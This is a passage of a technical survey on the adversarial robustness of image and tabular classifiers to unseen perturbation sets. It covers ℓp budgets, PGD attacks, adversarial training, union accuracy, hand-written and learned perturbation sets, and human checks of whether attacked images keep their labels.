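# Adversarial robustness to unseen perturbation sets: defining the allowed changes, sampling attacks and testing generalisation

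## What is a perturbation set, and what does it mean for an attack to be unseen?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. An attacker takes a picture that the classifier gets right and looks for a change that leaves the content plain to a human viewer but makes the classifier answer wrongly. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Nearly all defences assume that the defender knows in advance what sort of change to expect. Robustness to unseen perturbation sets is the ability to withstand changes that the defender did not plan for, and existing defences provide little of it.

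*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for test images with a change that is too small to notice but flips a network's prediction. The same altered images often fooled other networks, including ones with a different number of layers or different training examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with the standard example, a panda photograph that a network labels correctly and an identical-looking copy that it mislabels.

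Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation of why such small changes can matter so much. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of n input values by a weight and adding the results. An attacker who shifts every value by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. No value moves by more than ε, but the effect on the score grows with n, and an image has thousands of values. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough for the same reasoning to apply. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they changed a network's answer with shifts about the size of the smallest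 step an 8-bit image file can record.

### Perturbation sets and budgets

Calling a classifier robust requires specifying which changes to its input it is robust to. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) assigns each input x a set of changes that the attacker may make. The perturbation set S(x) contains every altered version of x that those changes can produce. An adversarial example is a member of S(x) that the model gets wrong.

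Researchers usually define S(x) by limiting the distance between the altered image and the original. An image is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and an ℓp norm measures the size of a change to that list. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The budget ε is the largest norm allowed. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each colour value may change by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale of an 8-bit image, and all of them may change at once.

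These sets overlap, but for the budgets in common use neither contains the other. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colours, so each image is 3,072 numbers. Changing every number by the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gives a change with ℓ2 length √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is far more than a common ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows. But an attacker with that ℓ2 budget can change a single colour value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ set forbids.

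A perturbation set must include only changes that leave the correct answer the same. Mądry and colleagues note that if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker may change each by more than 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly. A set can also be too narrow and leave out changes that plainly preserve the content. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change in every ℓp norm. A distance limit on pixel values is therefore at best a rough stand-in for changes that do not matter to a person.

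### Searching the set and training against the search

S(x) contains far too many images to check one by one, so an attack also needs a procedure for searching it. The standard one is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The search starts from a random point in S(x) and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which indicates for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It moves each value one short step in the harmful direction. If the resulting image lies outside S(x), the procedure replaces it with the nearest image inside, and this is the projection. Then it computes a fresh gradient at the new point and repeats. For an ℓ∞ set, one step is

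$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss, α for the step size and Π for the projection, which in the ℓ∞ case just clips each value back to within ε of the original. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against seven steps of 2 levels each, under a budget of 8 levels. (The name says descent although the attacker climbs the loss. It is descent on the negative of the loss.) The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues amounts to a single step of full size ε.

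PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the set. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of test images, the runs ended in different places but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Ordinary training chooses weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training chooses weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

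$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the defender solves the outer minimisation, with images and labels drawn from the distribution 𝒟. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, then takes an ordinary training step on the attacked images. Danskin's theorem shows that this procedure follows the gradient of the worst-case loss when the loss is smooth and the inner search is exact. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

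Adversarial training works because it searches for changes that cause errors. Goodfellow and colleagues compared it with training on random noise, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their network misclassified 89.4% of images from the one-step attack after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

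If the true worst-case loss is small, no image in S(x) fools the model, whatever method the attacker uses to look for one. This guarantee does not cover images outside S(x).

### One model against twelve attacks

Robustness to one perturbation set may carry over very little to others, as one row of results in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* shows. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, then attacked it in twelve ways. Eight of the attacks come from ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for robustness to attacks not used in training. StAdv warps the image by moving its pixels slightly, and ReColor shifts its colours.

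| Attack | What the attacker changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 91.1% |
| Glitch | colour channels, within horizontal bars | 80.3% |
| Wood | rings like wood grain over the image | 70.9% |
| ℓ2 (the training attack) | pixel values, limited in total distance | 70.0% |
| Gabor | patterned noise over the image | 66.9% |
| JPEG | the compressed form of the image | 64.2% |
| Elastic | positions of pixels, smoothly | 45.1% |
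| ReColor | colours | 33.7% |
| Kaleidoscope | coloured polygons over the image | 30.1% |
| ℓ∞ | pixel values, each limited separately | 29.4% |
| Snow | snowflakes over the image | 24.6% |
| Pixel | resolution, block by block | 15.0% |
| StAdv | positions of pixels | 0.8% |

The model's average accuracy over the twelve attacks is 44.3%. Its union accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly under all twelve, is 0.1%. Judged by its ℓ2 accuracy alone, the model seems fairly robust, but under StAdv it misclassifies more than 99 images in 100. Random guessing among ten classes would be correct on 10% of images.

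The ℓ∞ result is the easiest to explain because, by the arithmetic above, that attack may make changes more than three times as long as any in training. The other results are harder to compare because each attack has its own budget, and there is no common unit for an amount of snow and an amount of warping. For example, Elastic is an adaptation of StAdv with a smoother warp, yet the model scores 45.1% against one and 0.8% against the other. So the table does not show that the model handles wood grain better than the ℓ2 changes it trained on. It does show that a model can score well against its training attack and still fail almost completely against another.

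### From one set to a family of sets

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) had already objected to the standard rules, under which the attacker receives a random test image and may change it only within a small ℓp budget. They counted well over fifty recent papers that used much the same rules, but could not find a compelling example of a real system whose attackers face them. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright detector, but the viewers want the stream to succeed and will put up with cropping or a re-filmed television screen. A spammer builds an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. In such cases the attacker has to preserve some content or avoid suspicion, and neither requirement depends on pixel distance.

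Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, acknowledged that norm limits match real threats poorly, but valued them for being precise enough to test. They also thought that a model that fails even under these limits will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. This is a reasonable case for working on ℓp robustness first, but it gives no reason to expect that a model robust to ℓp attacks will also be robust to other kinds.

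Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested whether robustness to one attack carries over to others in an earlier version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. Their motivating example was advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to get past blockers trained on earlier ads. They defined an unforeseen attack as one that is unknown to the defence's designer and leaves the true label unchanged, and they trained 48 models against eight attacks. ℓ∞ training helped somewhat against attacks held out of training. But past a moderate budget, training against larger ℓ∞ changes kept raising the ℓ∞ score for a while as the score on the held-out attacks fell, because the defence was fitting to the attack used in training.

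Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in their general research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, asked researchers to study attacks that people can see and attacks "whose specifications are not known beforehand". They noted that malware need not resemble harmless software as long as it gets past the detector.

The resulting open problem has three parts. The first is to define a family of perturbation sets wide enough to include what attackers may really do, but narrow enough that the correct label stays the same. The second is to choose a distribution over the attacks in that family, for sampling attacks in training and weighting them in evaluation. The third is to test models on attacks held out of training, since a model can do well on every attack it trained on and still fail on a new one.

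The current version of the 2019 paper puts the quantity of interest into one formula. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, define the unforeseen robustness of a classifier f as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\;A\sim\mathcal{A}}\Big[\min_{x'\in S^{A}(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big]$$

Here 𝒜 is the distribution over attacks, and each attack A has its own perturbation set Sᴬ(x). The bracket is 1 if the classifier is right on every image in that set and 0 if it is wrong on any of them. The expectation averages this over images and attacks. The attack is chosen at random, but the attacker then searches for the worst image in the set rather than adding random snow or blur. The defender may not use the attacks in 𝒜 when building the defence.

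Union accuracy moves the minimum outward, so that it covers the choice of attack as well. For a list of attacks A₁ to Aₙ it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{i}\;\min_{x'\in S^{A_i}(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big]$$

If two attacks are tested on two images and each fools the model on a different image, the average accuracy is 50% and the union accuracy is zero. Union accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy under the most damaging attack, which is why a single attack, StAdv, reduces the accuracy of Dai and colleagues' model from 44.3% to nearly zero. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) set out both measures for the case where the defender knows the list of attacks. They regard the union as the more natural measure for security because a real attacker will use whichever attack works on a given image.

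Union accuracy seems right for a fixed list of attacks, but a list of unseen attacks has no natural end. Adding an attack can lower union accuracy but never raise it, so with enough inventive attacks it may fall near zero for every model and stop distinguishing between them. Average accuracy still distinguishes between models, but it depends on how the attacks are weighted, and nobody can observe the right weights. Kaufmann and colleagues give eight attacks equal weight, which is a sensible convention for a benchmark but not an estimate of what attackers will do, since attackers who study the defence will shift towards whatever it handles worst.

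### New changes, larger budgets and better searches

An attack can be "unseen" in several senses, and confusing them makes results easy to misread. In *Position*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) distinguish the attack space, which has a type (such as ℓ2) and a strength (such as 0.5), from the attack procedure that searches it. The type, strength and procedure may each be new to the defender.

The table shows a new type of change, where a model trained on changes limited by pixel distance is attacked with an image warp. Tramèr and Boneh consider a borderline case, in which the attacker splits the budget between ℓ∞ noise and a small rotation. The model has trained on both types of change, but the mixture lies outside the union of the two sets. They prove that, in a simple statistical model, mixing the two does more damage than choosing whichever one works better.

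Increasing the budget for a familiar type of attack is a milder form of novelty, because the new set contains the old one, but accuracy can still fall abruptly. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST model at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. It held up well at that budget but lost accuracy sharply just beyond it. Testing only at a small budget can also mislead. One of Kang and colleagues' ℓ2-trained models appeared to defend well against a small elastic warp, but tests with larger warps showed that the robustness had not transferred.

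An attacker with a better search explores the same perturbation set more thoroughly. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model scored 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. The model and the set were the same in both tests, so the first figure overstated the model's robustness. Other defences have been overestimated by much more. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported, and every case concerned how well the evaluators had searched the set.

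Carlini and colleagues argue that, to break a defence, an attack must stay within the perturbation set the defence was meant to cover. A better search that succeeds inside that set refutes the defence's claim, while an attack that uses a new kind of change or a larger budget shows that the claim was narrow but does not refute it.

A model can also appear to generalise because the attack searched poorly. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST model on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, and gradient-based attacks suggested that it was robust to all three. Attacks that didn't use gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%. Training had made the model's gradients uninformative, which is called gradient masking, so the gradient-based attacks had missed images that fooled it. When a model scores well on an attack it never trained on, it may therefore be robust to that kind of change, or the search may have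 failed. Kaufmann and colleagues try to make a failed search less likely by giving the attacker full access to the model and requiring that the defence let the attacker compute gradients. The search can still fail, because gradients that the attacker can compute may be uninformative.

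## How can a family of allowed changes be written down by hand?

Allowed changes have to leave the correct label intact, because a model that keeps its old answer after the label has changed counts as robust but is wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, express the requirement with a labelling oracle 𝒪. The oracle is an idealised human judge who gives each input its true label, or the symbol ⊥ if nobody could label it. An acceptable set satisfies

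$$\mathcal{O}(x') = \mathcal{O}(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \in S(x)$$

A set containing only x would meet this condition, so the set must also include the label-preserving changes that attackers can make.

If a distance limit defines the set, the critical budget for an image x with label y is the size of the smallest change that turns it into something else:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

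A budget below ε*(x) leaves out images that are further away but still show the same thing, and a model may get any of those wrong. A budget above ε*(x) lets in an image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues call such an image an invariance adversarial example if the model's answer stays the same, whereas an ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer but not the true label.

No single budget avoids both problems when the distance ranks images differently than a person would. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same ℓ2 size is imperceptible. An ℓ2 ball large enough to include the noise therefore also includes the pineapple image.

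A better distance would help, but a perfect one is as hard to write down as a perfect classifier. If every image were closer to the other images of its class than to anything else, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify any new image correctly, by picking the nearest example. Hand-written sets are therefore approximations, and the practical question is how inaccurate they are.

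### Changing the label within the budget

Tramèr and colleagues measured this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each test digit, their attack takes training images of other digits, shifts and rotates them slightly, and finds the one closest to the test digit. It then uses the difference between the two to guide what it changes. The ℓ0 version, which limits how many pixels may change, groups the differing pixels into clusters and copies only some of the clusters. Half of its successful images changed at most 25 of the 784 pixels.

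Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original. The ℓ0 attack succeeded on 55 of 100 digits. The ℓ∞ attack succeeded on 21 of 100 with a budget of 0.3 and on 37 of 100 with a budget of 0.4, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. One author did better than the algorithm by altering digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget, which changed the label in 88% of cases at 0.4.

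These images undermined a certified defence, which comes with a proof of its robustness. The proof guaranteed at least 87% accuracy under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. The model kept the original label on 96% of the 100 automatically generated images, but it agreed with the human judges on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade images. The proof was correct, but the changes it covered included some that turned one digit into another.

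Robust training made this failure more common. On the ℓ∞ images whose label had changed at 0.4, an undefended network agreed with the judges 51% of the time, while each of the five robust models agreed at most 27% of the time. For three of the five, the images lay outside the set the defence was meant to cover. The models still scored well on the normal test set because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so the test set contains few of the in-between images that would expose the mistake.

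The same problem has since turned up on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so it is not limited to MNIST, a special case with very large budgets. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined the 2,629 test images that a very robust model misclassified under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label them. An image counted as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence, and 727 images failed this test. In 39% of the failures, most of the people made the same mistake as the model. Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

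This was a small study with judges from the team. Some of the images were probably hard even before the attack, since the model got about 630 clean test images wrong. Even so, the judges' accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions. Fort (2025) adds two anecdotal cases in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. He showed a lecture audience images of a house and a sea that an attack had altered by at most 8/255. Most of the audience, choosing from a short list of classes, saw a road and a mountain, as the model did.

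A budget may therefore seem safe only because the models are weak. Meaningless noise is enough to fool a weak model, so the attack can succeed without finding the label-changing images in the set. A stronger model withstands the noise, so the search is more likely to end at an image that really looks like something else.

### The main hand-written sets

The ℓp ball is the simplest set to write down:

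$$S(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon\}$$

One family of allowed changes lets each pixel value change independently of the others. Most other families make pixels change together, which allows much larger changes without destroying the image's content.

A spatial warp leaves the colours alone and moves them. It gives each pixel position (i, j) a small displacement V(i, j) and fills that position with the colour found at the displaced point:

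$$x'(i,j)=x\big((i,j)+V(i,j)\big)$$

The displaced point usually falls between pixels, so the warp takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones. The budget limits the length of the displacements. Shifting the whole image by one pixel is a warp whose displacements all have length 1.

Recolouring does the opposite and leaves every pixel in its place. It applies one function g to the colour of every pixel:

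$$x'(i,j)=g\big(x(i,j)\big),\qquad \|g(c)-c\|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every colour } c$$

Pixels that had the same colour before the change still match afterwards, so the image gains no speckle, and a viewer will accept a larger shift than with noise added to each pixel independently. The limit on the shift must still depend on the task, because a large shift towards yellow hardly matters for a picture of a car but may make an orange look like a lemon.

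A patch attack may change a small region as much as it likes, as Dai and colleagues describe it, and may not touch the rest. With a mask m that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and arbitrary content p,

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The budget is the area of the region, and the attacker may also choose where it goes. This is a natural model of a sticker on a road sign. The label survives only if the patch neither hides the object nor shows a new one, and area alone can't guarantee either. The pineapple that replaced the goldfinch is in effect a patch.

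Wasserstein distance treats brightness as a quantity of material and measures how much work it takes to rearrange one image into the other. A transport plan Π states how much brightness moves from each pixel i to each pixel j, and a cost C states how far apart the two pixels are:

$$S(x)=\Big\{x' : \min_{\Pi\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\varepsilon,\ \ \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\ \ \sum_i\Pi_{ij}=x'_j\Big\}$$

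The two side conditions ensure that the plan starts from x and ends at x′, so both images must have the same total brightness. The Wasserstein distance is small if a thin line moves sideways by one pixel, and much larger if the same brightness moves to the far side of the image. An ℓp norm would give both changes the same size if neither new position overlapped the old one.

### A general recipe

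Writing a new set and a new search procedure for each kind of change is slow work. Kaufmann and colleagues use one recipe for all nineteen attacks in their collection, eighteen of them new. Each attack is a function A(x, δ) that takes an image x and a list of hidden variables δ and returns an altered image. The hidden variables might control the brightness of individual snowflakes or the bending of a pattern. A norm limit on δ defines the set, and the attacker looks for the δ that does most damage:

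$$S^{A,\varepsilon}(x)=\{A(x,\delta) : \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\},\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(A(x,\delta)),y\big)$$

With A(x, δ) = x + δ, this is the ordinary ℓp ball.

The recipe works because A is differentiable, so a small change in δ causes a predictable small change in the image. The attacker uses the chain rule to compute how the loss depends on δ through the pixels, then runs projected gradient descent on δ rather than on the pixels. The projection is easy because the allowed values of δ form a simple ball, even when the resulting images form a complicated shape. Using gradients makes the attack much stronger. When Kaufmann and colleagues tried 1,000 values of δ per image in a randomised grid search, accuracy stayed at 74.1%, but the gradient search reduced it to 7.2%.

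In the Wood attack, A draws rings like those in a sawn log. The pattern's value at horizontal position u and vertical position v, measured from the centre, is

$$F(u,v)=\sin\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$$

The square root is the distance from the centre, so every point at the same distance has the same value. The sine makes the values rise and fall as the distance grows, forming rings. The attack lays this pattern over the image. The hidden variables are the inputs to the function, and changing them bends the rings slightly. The attack searches for the bends that mislead the classifier most.

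Elastic is a spatial warp with one more step. The version from 2020, by Kang and colleagues, starts from a raw field of displacements W and smooths it with a Gaussian kernel G, which replaces each displacement by a weighted average of its neighbours:

$$V=G*W,\qquad \|W(i,j)\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for all } i,j$$

The attack then warps the image with V, using the formula above. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the kernel is 25 by 25 pixels. Neighbouring displacements in W that point in opposite directions mostly cancel, so the attacker can't scramble the image pixel by pixel and has to bend whole areas together. The gradient passes from the loss to the pixel values, then to the points where the warp samples the image, and finally through the smoothing to W.

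The JPEG attack changes the compressed form of the image. The JPEG format splits a picture into small blocks and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. The attack changes the strength of each wave by a limited amount, rounds the results as the format requires, and converts everything back into pixels. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attack needs a differentiable workaround for that step. Changing the strength of one wave adds a faint ripple to a whole block, which would take many coordinated changes to produce pixel by pixel.

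The formula for the set doesn't fully describe some attacks in the collection. Snow places its flakes at random and then adjusts only their intensity, and Kaleidoscope does much the same with coloured polygons. Each random draw gives a different set, and the attacker searches only the set that was drawn.

### Making budgets comparable

Budgets on δ have no common unit, so an attack can look devastating or harmless only because someone chose a large or small budget.

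In the 2020 version of the benchmark, Kang and colleagues measure an attack's strength by how hard it is to defend against for a model trained on it. The range of budgets starts at the largest one that such a model handles almost as well as clean images (within 3 percentage points of 87% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet). It ends where either the model's accuracy drops below 25% or the images start to confuse people. Kang and colleagues try budgets across this range, doubling each time, and record the best accuracy that adversarial training against the attack can reach at each one. They then keep the six budgets whose accuracies are closest to those for six reference budgets of the ℓ∞ attack. For Gabor, which overlays patterned noise, they keep six of ten budgets between 6.25 and 3,200.

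OpenAI's 2019 announcement of Kang and colleagues' work explains why calibration should use strong models. An attack with a large budget uses all of it only when the defence is strong enough to require it, so images made against a weak model make the attack look milder than it is.

This method makes attacks comparable in difficulty for one network design trained with one method, but not in how much they change the picture for a person. A kind of change that is hard for networks to learn gets a small budget even if people barely notice it.

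The current benchmark has three budgets for each attack and uses the middle one for its main score. Kaufmann and colleagues checked whether the labels still fit the attacked images by paying people to choose each image's class from a list or mark the image as too corrupted. They took the majority vote of four raters. The table gives the middle budgets for ImageNet alongside the results.

| Attack | Budget on δ | Labelled correctly | Marked corrupted or ambiguous |
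|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.4% | 4.2% |
| Gabor | 0.04 (ℓ∞) | 93.4% | 4.0% |
| JPEG | 3/255 (ℓ∞) | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.1 (ℓ∞) | 93.0% | 6.2% |
| Pixel | 5 (ℓ2) | 92.6% | 1.8% |
| Elastic | 0.25 (ℓ2) | 92.0% | 2.0% |
| Wood | 0.05 (ℓ∞) | 91.4% | 1.8% |
| Snow | 15 (ℓ2) | 90.0% | 3.2% |
| Glitch | 0.05 (ℓ∞) | 80.2% | 16.0% |

People labelled about 91% of the attacked images correctly on average, so most images kept their correct label. Glitch is the exception, and some of the Glitch images that models get wrong are unreadable to people too. The test was also fairly lenient, because raters were told that one of the listed labels was present. The study could check only the images that the search produced, whereas the requirement applies to every image in the set. The CIFAR-10 result above suggests that attacks on more robust models may change the correct label more often.

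### Combining changes

An attacker need not stop at one kind of change. Applying one attack to the output of another gives the set

$$\{A_2(A_1(x,\delta_1),\delta_2) : \|\delta_1\|\le\varepsilon_1,\ \|\delta_2\|\le\varepsilon_2\}$$

If δ = 0 leaves the image unchanged in both attacks, this set contains everything that either attack can produce alone, and usually much more. The order can matter, since warping an image after adding snow also bends the snowflakes. Two budgets that each preserve the label separately may not preserve it when the changes are combined. Tramèr and Boneh's mixed attacks avoid some of these problems by splitting one budget between the two changes instead of allowing each its full budget.

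Repeating a single kind of change causes the same problem, as Fort found in a published attack on one of his defences. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round stayed within 8/255 of its starting image, but it started from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph. The total change reached about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and could grow to 160/255. The researchers behind the attack accepted the correction. With the limit enforced on the total change, Fort measured an accuracy above 20% for a stronger version of the defence on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, compared with the almost zero originally reported.

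Combining changes can also show that a budget was too large. If the sets around a 3 and a 5 overlap, no classifier can be right on both, because it would have to give the shared image two labels. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST models against an attacker who first rotates and shifts a digit slightly and then adds ℓ∞ noise. Rotations and shifts bring digits of different classes closer together, and high robust accuracy became harder to reach as the noise budget grew. On images where the changes altered the correct label, these models agreed with people more often than models trained on noise alone, but at large budgets they still did worse than an undefended network.

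### Constraints for tables

Almost any grid of numbers is a valid image, but the columns in a table of customer records or network traffic have fixed meanings. A small ℓp change to such a table can therefore produce an impossible record, such as one with 2.3 open connections or one that is partly in two categories at once.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) describes AURORA, a tool for testing classifiers on tabular data. AURORA repairs each altered record by rounding values that must be whole numbers and keeping values within their valid range. Categories are one-hot encoded, which means each possible category has its own column and exactly one of those columns is 1. If an attack leaves several of these columns partly active, AURORA sets the highest to 1 and the others to 0.

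It also sets a limit on how far a plausible change may go. The distance between two records combines the straight-line distance over the numerical columns with a count of the category columns that differ. With C categorical features and a set N of numerical ones, the limit is

$$\text{Threshold}=2C+\sum_{j\in N}\big|\mathrm{median}(X_j)\big|$$

where X_j holds the values of feature j in the clean data. The factor 2 is there because switching a category changes two columns, one from 1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1. Records beyond the threshold stay in the evaluation but count for less, down to a tenth of the normal weight at twice the threshold. The set has a soft edge instead of a sharp one.

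The threshold allows large changes. For a table with three categorical features and two numerical ones with medians of 0.4 and 1.5, it comes to 7.9. An attacker could switch all three categories, using 6 of the 7.9, and still have 1.9 left for the numerical features. The result might describe a different customer. AURORA checks whether a record could exist, not whether it still has the same label. A network intrusion keeps its label only if the altered traffic still carries out the attack, and a rule about ranges and categories cannot establish that.

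### Removing the limit

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed not describing the allowed changes. The attacker may submit any image, as long as people agree on what it shows. In the oracle's terms, the allowed inputs are all those with 𝒪(x′) ≠ ⊥, whether or not they resemble a known photograph. This avoids the problem of a set that is too small, because warps, snow and newly taken photographs are all allowed. It also avoids the problem of label-changed images, because people judge the label of each submission afresh. Brown and colleagues wanted models that never make a confident mistake, which would protect against accidents as well as attacks.

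The task is meant to be as easy as possible without being trivial. The model has to tell birds from bicycles and may abstain when unsure. It must answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of clean images, so it can't abstain on everything. Attackers get the model's code and weights, and a single confident mistake on an unambiguous image breaks the defence. A defence that remains unbroken for 90 days wins the main prize.

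Nearly all of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "unambiguous". At least three people judge each submission, and one doubtful vote is enough to reject it. The object must be a real bird or bicycle, not a toy or a painting, and it must fill at least half of the picture with no part cut off or hidden. Defenders can appeal to a review board. Each team may submit only ten images a day, because people have to look at all of them. These rules make the verdicts more reliable, but they exclude many pictures that an ordinary person would label without hesitation, such as a bird half hidden behind a branch.

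The contest's warm-up round used three fixed attacks. Brown and colleagues warned that a defence can easily beat fixed attacks without making a model more robust. Their demonstration, which adds random noise to the input and rounds the model's output to 0 or 1, stops two of the three attacks in this way. In December 2019 an entry scored 100% on the whole warm-up, according to the contest's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* page, which still lists the full contest as in preparation. The code repository last changed in September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples* listing.

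A one-sided version did take place in 2021. In the contest described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), contestants attacked models they had no access to, using altered ImageNet pictures that were supposed to keep their meaning and look good. Human referees scored each picture 0 or 1 for whether it kept its meaning and 1 to 5 for quality, according to *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022).

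Some researchers add the stricter condition that people should not notice the alteration. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had 346 people rate real and altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and required the two averages to lie within 0.2 of each other. All six unrestricted attacks they tested failed. Failing is only weak evidence that the correct labels changed, and many attackers have no need to go unnoticed. Collecting human judgements also takes a lot of work. For the first attack, Fazlija and colleagues invited 128 people but could use the ratings of only 74, after tests for colour vision, comprehension and attention had removed 38 of the others. Adversarial training produces new attacked images for every batch, far more than people could check, so a rule that depends on human judges can't be used in training, though it can be used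 to test a finished model.

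## Can the allowed changes be learned from data or from a model of human vision?

Hand-written sets are quick enough to use in training, but someone has to program each kind of change. In 2020 two research teams used neural networks instead. One team trained a network on pairs of original and altered images, so that it could alter new images in similar ways. The other allowed every image within a fixed distance of the original, measured by a network in a way that roughly matches human judgement of how different two images look.

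### Learning a set from pairs of images

It is hard to write a formula for how a photograph of a room would change if the lamp moved, but easy to move the lamp and take another photograph. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, start from pairs of this kind, each with an original image x and an altered version x̃. They train a generator g that takes x and a list of numbers z, called a code, and returns an altered image. A limit on the code defines the set:

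$$S(x)=\{g(z,x):\|z\|\le\varepsilon\}$$

This is Kaufmann and colleagues' recipe with a trained network in place of a programmed function.

The generator is one of three networks in a conditional variational autoencoder, or CVAE. The encoder receives both images and outputs a normal distribution over codes that might describe the change from x to x̃. The prior network receives only x and outputs a normal distribution over the codes to expect for that image, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The generator, also called the decoder, turns a code and the original into an altered image. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the altered image:

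$$\log p(\tilde x|x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q(z|\tilde x,x)}\big[\log p(\tilde x|z,x)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|\tilde x,x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)$$

Here q is the encoder's distribution and p(z|x) is the prior. The expectation is high when the generator can rebuild x̃ from the encoder's codes, and in this model it amounts to a penalty on squared error. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. Without the KL penalty, the encoder could put codes anywhere, and a ball of codes would be a poor guide to which changes are realistic.

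After training, Wong and Kolter rescale the codes so that the prior for every image becomes a standard normal distribution. The set is then a ball of rescaled codes u with ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε, where z = μ(x) + σ(x)·u. They encode held-out pairs and set ε to the largest distance from the origin, because they would rather have a set that is too large than one that leaves out real changes.

### What a learned set should contain

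Wong and Kolter propose two tests for a learned set. The necessary subset property requires the set to contain a close match for each real altered image, so that for some x′ in S(x)

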